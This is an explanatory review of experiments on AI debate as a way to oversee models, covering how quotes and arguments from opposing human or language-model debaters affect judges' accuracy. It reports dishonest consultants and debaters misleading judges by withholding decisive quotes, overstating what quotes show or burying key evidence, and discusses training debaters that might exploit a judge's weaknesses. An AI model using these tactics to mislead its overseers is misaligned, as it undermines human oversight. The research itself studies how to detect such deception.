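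Christiano's reply was about QuALITY, which he contrasted with the questions Barnes had studied, so it doesn't refute her argument about subtext. Bowman accepted that debate would reach the wrong answer in some cases that matter. He wanted to know which kinds of question it could settle, and whether it would fail gracefully on the others by ending in a draw. A draw would be a reasonable result for a question about subtext if neither debater could produce good evidence, but a judge who took a quote literally might instead feel sure of the wrong answer.

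### Finding quotes for literary interpretations

Literary critics regularly support claims about subtext with quotes, so suitable quotes must sometimes exist. In *RELiC*, Thai, Chang and colleagues (2022) collected about 78,600 excerpts from scholarly writing, each quoting one of 79 works, mostly novels. They removed the quote from each excerpt and asked models to find it in the book, given up to four sentences of the critic's text on either side.

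One critic argues that when Elizabeth turns down a walk with Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*, she groups him with the snobbish Bingley sisters. The evidence is her remark to them, "You are charmingly grouped, and appear to uncommon advantage." On its own, the remark reads as a compliment, so a judge who saw nothing else could easily take it as evidence that Elizabeth admires them.

In 9.4% of cases, the best model ranked the right passage first among an average of 4,888 candidates. People could not reasonably compare thousands of passages, so Thai and colleagues gave experts with English degrees three candidates for each quote, from *Pride and Prejudice*. At least two of the three experts chose correctly for 93.5% of the quotes, compared with 67.5% for the best model and 33.3% for guessing. The two wrong passages shared words with the critic's text, which often misled the models.

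In one case, the critic wrote that a single word reveals Mrs Bennet's idea of marriage as a market. The experts identified the word as "got", in her remark that Jane "would have got Mr. Bingley if she could". The critic could point to the word behind the interpretation, which Barnes found debaters often couldn't do. But critics publish the interpretations they can support, and have far longer to think about them than a debater does, so we can't tell from the dataset how many sound interpretations have no such quote.

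In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) repeated the task with models that could read a whole novel. They kept 292 excerpts about seven books after removing any that were faulty or gave away the answer.

| | All 292 excerpts | 40 excerpts also attempted by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.0% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 50.7% | 50.0% |
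| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.1% | 15.0% |
| Human expert | not tested | 55.0% |

Gemini found 25 of the 40 quotes and the human expert found 22, too small a difference to show that the model was better. The expert was one of the two researchers and had already read the novels. The improvement over earlier models is clearer, since the best system of 2022 found fewer than one quote in ten, though on a noisier set of excerpts. Gemini took about 45 seconds per quote, and the expert took about 12 minutes.

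The models still missed some differences in tone. One critic describes Chillingworth, the villain of *The Scarlet Letter*, as a figure from melodrama. The missing quote describes a "writhing horror" that twists across his face like a snake. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and o3 chose a calmer description of his appearance that mentions his uneven shoulders. The expert had considered that passage too, but decided the snake image was more melodramatic.

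In another case, the expert and Gemini chose the same passage from *Frankenstein*, about the public's reaction to a speech in court, and both were marked wrong because the critic had quoted something else. Thai and Iyyer point out that several passages may support one interpretation, so the scores probably understate how often the answers were reasonable. The models also quoted too much. Gemini's answers were on average three times as long as the critic's quotes, and the expert's were about twice as long. A debater with a strict quote limit would have to cut them and risk losing the context that made them convincing.

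Both versions of the task assume the critic's interpretation is right without testing it. A model that can find the best quote to show that Elizabeth was being sarcastic may be equally good at finding one to show that she was being polite, and it could be the same sentence.

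## Do quotes chosen by opposing debaters help human judges?

Quotes from opposing debaters help human judges, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the debaters' arguments help further. In 2022, judges who could skim a story answered more questions correctly when they also saw quotes for both answers, but adding arguments to the quotes did not improve their accuracy. In 2023, judges who saw only quoted parts of the story did better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser. Researchers from one New York University group led all of these experiments and took their questions from QuALITY.

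### Quotes with and without arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 professional writers to read whole texts, mostly science-fiction stories. Each question had two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. For each option, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three quotes of up to 250 characters each. The writers did not respond to each other. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

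The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story and then up to 30 more seconds to choose an answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotes for both options, and some saw the story, quotes, and arguments. Judges could click on a quote to go to its place in the story and read the lines around it.

About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both timed and untimed QuALITY readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with quotes, and 71.7% with quotes and arguments. On the other questions, judges also did best with quotes but no arguments and worst with only the story.

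More time would probably not have made the arguments useful. Half of the judges who saw them answered within 57 seconds, and in a pilot, time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy. Distrust may have mattered more than the time limit. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. The judges who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who used them.

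Judges also favoured whichever answer had more quotes. Each additional quote for an answer raised the share of judges who chose it by 2.8 percentage points when they saw only quotes, and by 4.2 points when they also saw arguments. This could be sensible if right answers are easier to support, but a writer can usually find several quotes for a wrong answer too.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) found a similar pattern when people checked facts with an AI assistant. It tested ten kinds of assistance on sentences written by the AI model Gemini. People rated the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident, and the fact-checker rated the other 1,638. Accuracy across all the sentences was 89.3% when people had no assistance and 91.3% when they saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotes. When they also saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence,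 they tended to follow its mistakes. But even the quotes stopped helping as people gained practice. The quotes also came from one assistant trying to be accurate, not from two opponents.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested explanations that argue for and against a claim. According to Jain and colleagues, such explanations make people less likely to accept a wrong AI answer but more likely to reject a right one.

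### Adding counter-arguments

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had not helped because nobody answered them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they had new writers respond to the existing arguments, with rebuttal quotes if they wished.

One question asks for the main concern of an alien ship carrying off a group of humans. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer has them going to bounty hunters who are after them. Both of the original writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters "will be displeased" if the humans arrive damaged. The writer defending the right answer took the remark literally, and the other argued that wanting captives undamaged is typical of bounty hunters. The quote fits both answers because it doesn't identify the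 masters. The writer defending the right answer also pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is true but impossible to show with a quote.

In the second round, the writer arguing against the right answer quoted a comparison of the humans to "rabbits in a snare" as a sign of bad intentions. The writer arguing against the bounty-hunter answer quoted a more useful line, in which the ship says its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". That motive doesn't suit bounty hunters, so here the second round produced better evidence than the first.

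Across all the questions, however, the counter-arguments made little difference. The judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a group that took part in a pilot. They had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment, and answered after the first round and again after the second. They could also abstain. The bonuses at first made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 60% sure, and this threshold later rose to 75%. The last column leaves out the abstentions.

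| What the judge saw besides the story | Abstaining pays below | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 60% | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Quotes and rebuttal quotes | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Quotes and arguments | 60% | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Quotes, arguments and replies to both | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Quotes | 75% | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
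| Quotes and rebuttal quotes | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Quotes and arguments | 75% | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Quotes, arguments and replies to both | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

When the bonus favored abstaining only if a judge was less than 60% confident, judges who read arguments had an error rate about three percentage points higher than those who didn't, and more of their errors were confident. The difference was not statistically significant and disappeared under the stricter bonuses. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction.

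Poorly written arguments do not seem to explain the result. When the researchers reread a sample, they gave the arguments and counter-arguments average ratings between 7.1 and 7.9 out of 10, and judged that at least 85% of the counter-arguments responded to the argument they were meant to answer.

Parrish and colleagues noticed two kinds of questions. Some had one answer that was plainly false, so its defender had to lie or take facts out of context. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both sides could argue almost equally well. The researchers suspected that interpretive questions made debate especially difficult, which fits Barnes's experience with debates about subtext.

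After these results, Bowman wrote that the group was "still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task" and not with such tight limits on time and discussion.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In the next experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges and let them question the debaters. Judges also chose when to stop, and lost 0.05 points for each extra round. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure expects a score of about −0.47, and one who is 92% sure expects −0.40, so becoming even two percentage points surer would more than make up for the penalty of another round.

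Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from the university debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or adviser, but the judges were always people.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge chose correctly | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
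| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

Judges of human debates were right more often than judges of human consultancies, even though they saw less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). Human debate was also the only procedure in which judges scored better than −1, the score they would have got by guessing and stopping immediately.

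An average of −0.89 is still low for judges who were right 84% of the time. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and in human debates even judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Some failed debates ended with a judge who felt sure of the wrong answer, not in the draw Bowman had hoped for.

### Why consultants quoted more and misled more

A consultant argues unopposed and may be lying, so a judge has little reason to believe their claims without quotes. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent had the chance to refute it and didn't. Michael and colleagues think this difference is why consultants quoted more than debaters. But a dishonest consultant chooses all of the quotes and may leave out the one that matters, however many they provide.

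For example, in the debate transcripts about a story called "The Cool War," the judge has to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold weapons to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the consultancy, the adviser defended the wrong answer with a genuine quote, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The adviser also quoted the passage in which Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice, but left out a later passage in which he plants it in a stolen car. The judge asked what a defender of the other answer would quote. The adviser mentioned that the Cubans are later arrested, but presented this as weak evidence. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which did not help either.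 After eleven turns from the adviser, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

In the debate on the same question, the judge was 70% confident in the wrong answer after the opening statements. The honest debater had quoted the Cubans' arrest, but the judge didn't see how Pashkov had framed them and asked for an explanation. The debater then quoted the line in which Pashkov "dropped the invoice he had lifted from the Cubans" in the stolen car. The judge noticed that the opponent hadn't contested this evidence and ended the debate 99% sure of the right answer. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so the transcripts illustrate how a consultant can mislead a judge but don't show how often consultants do.

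Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. They could not expect to raise that to 50% by refusing to answer questions and leaving the judge to guess, because the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, and a refusal would look like an admission that it is wrong. Judges chose correctly in about 88% of honest consultancies, assuming honest and dishonest ones were equally common.

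The researchers then looked for the causes of every wrong verdict in the human sessions. A verdict could have more than one, and this table leaves out some of the rarer causes.

| Cause | Consultancy errors | Debate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | not applicable |
| Honest side did not use important evidence when needed | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
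| Dishonest side appealed to a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| Judge misunderstood the question | 4% | 17% |
| Question was faulty or its "right" answer was wrong | 4% | 13% |

The percentages are consistent with 25 wrong verdicts in consultancies and 24 in debates, so the top two figures, 52% and 46%, represent 13 and 11 sessions. In both groups, the judge often never saw the evidence that would have settled the question. In the consultancies, the only person who could have shown it wanted to hide it, but in the debates, one debater had a strong incentive to show it and failed to.

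Michael and colleagues conclude that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, because honest debaters would get better at finding the missing quotes. Consultancy should get worse, because dishonest consultants would get better at hiding them. This is plausible, but as they acknowledge, skill would also help the dishonest debater, who might learn to raise so many side issues that the judge overlooks a decisive quote. In 38% of debate errors, the judge already missed an argument that the honest debater had made clearly.

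The honest consultants were not much better at using evidence. The 40% figure suggests that dishonest consultants caused about 19 of the 25 wrong verdicts, which leaves only about six involving honest ones. The researchers blamed an honest consultant's poor use of evidence in five sessions.

### The GPT-4 debaters

GPT-4 was a much weaker debater than the students, so its sessions offer another way to compare levels of skill. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4 debates and 84% of human debates, but in 80% of GPT-4 consultancies and 74% of human consultancies. This fits the prediction about skill. However, neither GPT-4 result differs significantly from either human result, and people and models differ in more than skill.

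GPT-4 was especially bad at quoting. In debates, it used about a quarter of the available space for new quotes, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. In its debate about "The Cool War", both sides quoted Pashkov's line about a disturbance in each of their first four turns. They argued about what the line meant while the judge kept asking for other evidence.

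The model was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. They learned to ask it to summarise the story or discuss the other answer, and its replies often revealed the truth. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be because it was trained to be helpful and honest. These results come from a 2023 model, and later language-model debaters have been more persuasive.

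### Why did the experiments disagree?

The experiments of 2022 and 2023 differed in many ways at once, and any of the differences could have mattered.

| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study | Hidden-text study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Five minutes per judgment | Quotes only |
| Exchanges | One argument per side | One argument and one reply per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
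| Text limit | 500 characters per argument, plus quotes | Existing arguments, plus replies | 750 characters per turn, including quotes |
| Quote limit | Three quotes of 250 characters per argument | Same, plus optional rebuttal quotes | 250 characters per turn |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 freelancers | Debaters and researchers |
| Comparison | The story alone, or with quotes | The story with quotes | One adviser, wrong half the time |
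| Result | Quotes helped, arguments did not | Arguments and replies did not help | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |

Michael and colleagues give three main explanations for their better result: the story was hidden, the debates had no fixed length, and judges could ask questions.

A debate can help judges more when the story is hidden, because a judge who has seen nothing starts at 50%. Judges in the single-turn study were already right about two-thirds of the time after skimming the story, and may have trusted their own reading more than either writer. Even with the story hidden, debate may add little to what quotes alone provide, since judges in the two-turn study were right about 81% of the time with only quotes to help them.

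But debate can beat consultancy even without a hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o, which had relevant scientific sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. The final verdict was right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right, compared with 37% when the consultant was wrong. A dishonest adviser could therefore mislead these people more easily than the judges at New York University, who had been trained for the task and had no prior opinion to defend.

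An open-ended debate puts pressure on both sides because an opponent may challenge any false claim in the next round. The writers in the two-turn study never had to defend their original arguments, since other people wrote the replies and the exchange ended there. Judges who stopped after one round also made a quarter of the errors in the hidden-text debates. But these debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, not much longer than two turns, and Rahman and colleagues found an advantage for debate with exactly three rounds. The expectation of another reply may matter more than the number of replies.

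There is less evidence on whether questions from judges help. In pilot debates where judges couldn't ask questions, Michael and colleagues found that judges stayed confused about basic points, and honest debaters often agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. The judge's question about how Pashkov framed the Cubans also helped bring out the decisive quote. But consultancy judges could ask questions too, and they still did worse than debate judges.

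Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates with no hidden text and no questions from the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments for three rounds. The share of people with the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

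This suggests that debate can help without questions, but the result is weaker than it looks. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief. The debate group's accuracy therefore started below 50%, so guessing alone would have raised it. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom were right after the debate. If all 92 had guessed, there would have been about a 9% chance of at least 53 being right.

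The comparison groups may explain more of the disagreement than any of these features. In the 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, judges who saw no arguments still had quotes from both sides, whereas consultancy judges had quotes from only one. If debate helps mainly because an opponent looks for evidence that the other side would leave out, the judges in the Parrish studies already had most of the benefit before reading any arguments. Arguments could then add nothing to quotes from both sides even though debate beats consultancy.

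None of the three studies tested judges who saw the quotes from both sides of a hidden-text debate but not the arguments. Such judges might do much worse, because a quote from an unread story can be hard to understand. For example, a line about a dropped invoice means little to someone who does not know whose invoice it is or why the car matters. Judges who could skim the story, or click on a quote to see it in context, needed an explanation less.

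### How much did debate help?

Some readers of the hidden-text study thought its result was too modest to call promising. One objected that the difference of ten percentage points was small, barely significant (p = 0.04), and the only significant difference in accuracy among the four kinds of session. Comparing every pair of the four groups would take six tests, and a standard correction for that many would require p to be below about 0.008.

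Julian Michael, who led the study, replied that the researchers had expected a difference between human debate and human consultancy from the start. This was their main comparison, so they had not searched six pairs of conditions for a significant difference. Michael also argued that the experiment probably understated the value of debate. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to a story that takes about half an hour to read, and a persistent judge could learn a lot from a consultant by asking questions. Each debate took about two hours of people's time in total, which kept the samples small.

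The reply answers the point about multiple tests, but the statistical evidence is still fragile. The reported figures imply that judges were right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies. If judges had been wrong in one more debate, p would have been about 0.06. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from roughly zero to 21 percentage points. If the true difference is ten points, an experiment would need about 250 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller experiments that find a significant difference tend to overestimate it.

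The debates and consultancies were also not perfectly matched. Human debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, and the mix of participants changed over those months. By the time regular feedback sessions began, the participants were well practiced at debates but still learning how to question a consultant. This may have made consultancy look worse than it would with experienced judges. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between individual judges, the result was still statistically significant, but only barely (p = 0.049).

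The later study by Rahman and colleagues also found a ten-point difference, with 448 sessions of each kind, which makes a real advantage more likely. However, the same 68 people judged all the sessions, and the debaters were language models.

The researchers also disagreed with their critics about what the remaining errors meant. They thought more careful judges could have avoided many of the errors in debates, whereas errors in consultancies often came from an adviser outmanoeuvring the judge. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, but both were members of the research team and knew the procedure unusually well. The other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or about 80%. Picking the best judges after the fact also exaggerates what careful judging can achieve, since some people will have perfect records partly by luck.

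The following year, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) still presented the result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models are strong enough. But he acknowledged that it came from a single kind of task, and that tests without a hidden text, using weaker models as judges, had not found a benefit.

The choice of questions also limits the result. Michael and colleagues dropped questions that a sentence or two could settle. Including them might have raised accuracy in debate, and perhaps in consultancy too. They also kept only questions on which every untimed reader had chosen the official answer, which removed most of the disputed interpretations. In the two-turn study, both sides had argued about equally well on questions of that kind.

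Some disputed questions remained. After each session, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it completely arguable 10% of the time and leaned towards the other answer another 3% of the time. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that a judge who understood the story would agree with the official answers only about 92.5% of the time. Debate fell about eight percentage points short of that estimate, and consultancy about eighteen.

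## What happens when language models choose and judge the quotes?

When language models debate a text that the judge cannot see, both human and model judges pick the right answer more often than they do without help. Verified quotes seem to provide most of the benefit, and letting debaters add their own arguments can reduce that benefit. Debate helps less reliably when the judge can see everything the debaters can.

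### Debates between models in 2024

Khan and colleagues tested debate on QuALITY stories in late 2023 and early 2024, mostly with GPT-4-Turbo, which newer models have long surpassed. Two copies of the model read the story and argued for opposing answers over three rounds. They wrote at the same time, so each could respond only to the other's arguments from earlier rounds. Each argument could be up to 150 words long, including quotes. In a consultancy, the single adviser could write up to 300 words per round, so the judge read at most 900 words either way.

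A program marked each quote as verified or unverified by string matching, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had the model write sixteen versions of each argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, then chose the version it rated most convincing.

| Help given to the judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
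| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

With no help, the model did no better than a coin toss. People who saw only the question and answers were right 60% of the time, but on a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same question twice. The improvement from 60% to 88% is therefore approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same 47 questions. The 21 human judges were also chosen from a group of 30 because they tended to agree with one another and explained their answers well.

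Human judges who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than those who only read the finished debate. Model judges did worse when a model asked questions during the debate. These results count against the explanation that the 2023 debates between people succeeded because judges could ask questions.

In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotes poorly. Often the story contained a passage that plainly settled the question, but the debater left it out or repeated an earlier quote instead. In 26% of the debates judged wrongly, the right answer was hard to show with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text (a mistake could have more than one cause). Missing evidence was also the most common problem in consultancies, where a dishonest adviser withheld it.

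Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among twenty debaters of different strengths. Debaters that won more often also led the judge to the right answer more often, because their advantage over weaker debaters was larger when they defended right answers than wrong ones. In consultancies, however, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. The researchers who ran the 2023 debates had predicted both effects.

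Choosing arguments for their persuasiveness can help the honest debater more than the dishonest one, even when the model that chooses them has not read the story. This happens if clear, verified quotes help persuade that model and the right answer has more of them.

### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues then tested the quotes and the arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The order was the same for debate and consultancy.

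Arguments without quotes did worst because a debater could invent events and the judge couldn't tell which were real. Free argument also helps the wrong side when quotes are available, because a debater can claim that a quote shows more than it does.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a transcript in which two debaters disagree about why a family is travelling together. One writes that the story "explicitly" gives a missionary purpose, and quotes a character's remark that "we can have all the babies we want". The other writes that the motive is "explicitly" financial, and quotes a grandfather who made a hundred million dollars. Neither quote states why the family is travelling. A judge who saw only the quotes would probably notice this, but a judge who also reads the word "explicitly" twice may assume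 that the story states one of the two motives.

Arguments can reduce accuracy even if they are equally persuasive on both sides. Suppose the honest debater has the clearer quote on 80% of questions, and a judge who sees only quotes always sides with the clearer one. The judge is then right 80% of the time. Now suppose that arguments distract the judge from the quotes on a third of the questions, and that the judge is right on only half of those. Accuracy falls to 70%:

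(2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 50%) = 70%

A perfectly rational judge would do no worse after reading the arguments, since it could ignore them. It might even do better, because it could learn from them who is speaking in a quote or what "it" refers to. But the arguments evidently hurt GPT-4-Turbo's judgments more than they helped.

A model judge did better with bare quotes than with explanations. The experiments with human debaters had left open how judges would do with quotes from both sides but no arguments when they couldn't see the story, and this result partly answers that question. It may not hold for people, since the human judges who gained nothing from added arguments in 2022 could look at the story. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because bare quotes are unnatural for people to read.

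The debaters' honesty may also have made quotes alone seem more reliable than they are. Models trained to be helpful and honest sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Such a debater may choose weak quotes for a false claim, and the judge can easily see that they are weak when no argument accompanies them. A debater more willing to lie might be better at misleading the judge with quotes alone.

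#### Which quotes did strong debaters use?

Stronger debaters preferred longer verified quotes, while weaker ones more often repeated quotes or made them up. Models that are good at copying may also be good at arguing, so this does not prove that longer quotes win debates. Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence. When the researchers selected the most persuasive of several arguments, or had a model revise its argument after criticism, the debaters used more verified quotes on average.

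In a survey during the study, 13 of 16 human judges said they relied mostly on quotes. Model judges were less careful and sometimes accepted unverified quotes, against their instructions. They also favoured longer arguments, even when they were worse, so the researchers set strict word limits. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, and in some of these cases its confidence was above 98% both times.

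### What happens when developers train the debaters?

Choosing the best of sixteen arguments doesn't change the model, but training could change how it argues and might teach it to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes experiments that trained a debater and a judge together, both based on Claude 2. The debater wrote one argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opposing argument. The argument the judge preferred received a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference, and the other received an equal penalty. The judge learned to predict the right answers. The researchers then tested both models on 500 new questions.

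| Training steps | Judge who read the debate | Judge who saw only the question and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The judge that saw no debate did not improve with the same kind of training, so the judge that read debates had learned something about reading them. The debaters' contribution is less clear. They became more convincing, but stronger debaters had no strong effect on any given judge's accuracy. The judge also needed questions with known answers to learn from. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, so the plan was to train a judge where the answers are known and then use it on new kinds of task.

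The debaters had no quote limit and could have tried to paste in the whole story. They didn't, and the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant throughout training.

Arnesen and colleagues got a different result a year later. They trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win two-round debates against itself. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches. The researchers played out the rest of the debate after each one and trained the model to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts. It was four percentage points more accurate with the last version of the debater than with the first. The judge did not change while the debater was trained, so the improvement must have come from the debaters.

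By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Advisers trained for consultancy quoted 70% fewer, although this varied so much between cases that the trend was barely significant. In these advisers' second speech, 98% of what they quoted repeated their first. The judge was no more accurate with trained advisers than with untrained ones.

Having an opponent probably explains this difference. An unsupported assertion looks weak beside a rival's quote, but an adviser has no rival and can rely on whatever habits please the judge. When the researchers replaced the judge with GPT-4o, the debaters that had won most under the old judge still won most (a correlation of 0.98). For advisers, the correlation was only 0.51, so much of what they had learned was specific to the original judge.

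Arnesen and colleagues also separated the value of hearing both sides from the value of letting the sides reply to each other:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate was nine points more accurate than consultancy, and seven of those points remained when the two sides never saw each other's speeches. Debates with one round, in which nobody could reply, were also as accurate as debates with two. Either the debaters were poor at refuting each other or the judge did not benefit from their refutations. These results support the idea that, at least for stories and small models, debate helps mainly because somebody looks for evidence on each side.

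### Does hiding the text guarantee the result?

A judge who has not seen the story knows almost nothing about it, so nearly any genuine information will help. Debate might look good in these experiments only because the alternative is so bad. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) objected that such judges are "artificially" limited to short verified quotes. Future AI systems will probably also surpass people in reasoning, mathematics and creativity, and experiments that hide a story from the judge don't test these abilities.

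Kenton and colleagues compared three tasks with a hidden text and six without, using 128 questions from each task. The hidden texts were QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles and expert explanations of hard science questions. The other tasks covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and one included pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four judges. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone. It leaves out the picture task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge and on which debate made no significant difference.

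| Judge | With a hidden text, debate was | With nothing hidden, debate was |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | not significantly different |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

So the objection is largely right about these models. The weakest judge could not use a debate even when it had nothing else to go on, and the strongest judge did better without a debate when it could see the whole problem. But the last row is a poor test of supervision because the judge was the same model as the debaters.

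Khan and colleagues had similar trouble before they settled on QuALITY. They had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions with no hidden text. On nine of them, it did worse with debate than with the best method without debate. Debates between stronger GPT-4 models did not help Claude 2 as a judge either. When no text is hidden, a judge can ignore the debate and use its own knowledge, and the debaters often gave up when they had to defend a plainly false answer. Stories suited debate better because it is easier to find quotes for either side.

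Debates on the two kinds of task also failed for different reasons. In the hidden-text debates judged by people, the main problem was a missing quote, which good quotes solve. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, and in eleven of them the judge had made a logical error, which good quotes do not fix. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opposing argument, but the judge did not follow.

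Kenton and colleagues interpret the earlier comparison of quotes and arguments in the same way. They argue that if quotes alone work best, then checking the quotes contributes more than the debate itself, and that a supervisor of very capable AI may have no comparable tool for checking its claims. For example, a program can't confirm a step in a legal or moral argument by matching strings.

Even in tasks that normally hid the text from the judge, every judge, including the weakest, did best when it could read the text. Quotes are therefore useful as a substitute when a judge cannot read everything. Persuasive debaters improved accuracy less than they had in the earlier study, and the improvement was clearer in hidden-text tasks than in others.

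#### How artificial is a hidden text?

Access to information is still an advantage. An AI system that has read every file in a large software project, or all the evidence in a lawsuit, knows things that its supervisor doesn't, and the supervisor may never have time to read it all. The supervisor is in nearly the same position as a judge who has not read the story. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* says that differences in ability will probably matter more in the end, but that debates about hidden texts may work in similar ways and were easier to study with the models of the time. Dan Valentine, who worked on the experiments with Khan, agreed with a critic that debate needed results from other kinds of task.

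The judge is not allowed to look at the text, which is the more artificial part of the experiments. A real supervisor could often open a file at the quoted line and read the surrounding text, although *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* warns that partial checking can backfire.

Consultancy is also a somewhat artificial comparison for debate, because the researchers force the adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the model choose which answer to defend on the hidden-text tasks, it chose the right one 88% of the time. Judges were then more accurate with a lone adviser than with a debate, because they tended to believe the adviser, who was usually right. Debate did better on the questions the model got wrong, where a supervisor is most needed.

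The wording of the instructions can also change what a judge sees. Kenton and colleagues found that models asked for a "quote" often picked something a character says and ignored the narration, and sometimes extracted nothing from articles with no characters. Asking for a "passage" worked better. Since characters can lie or be mistaken, the choice of word could affect both how much evidence the judge gets and how reliable it is.

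### Experiments since 2025

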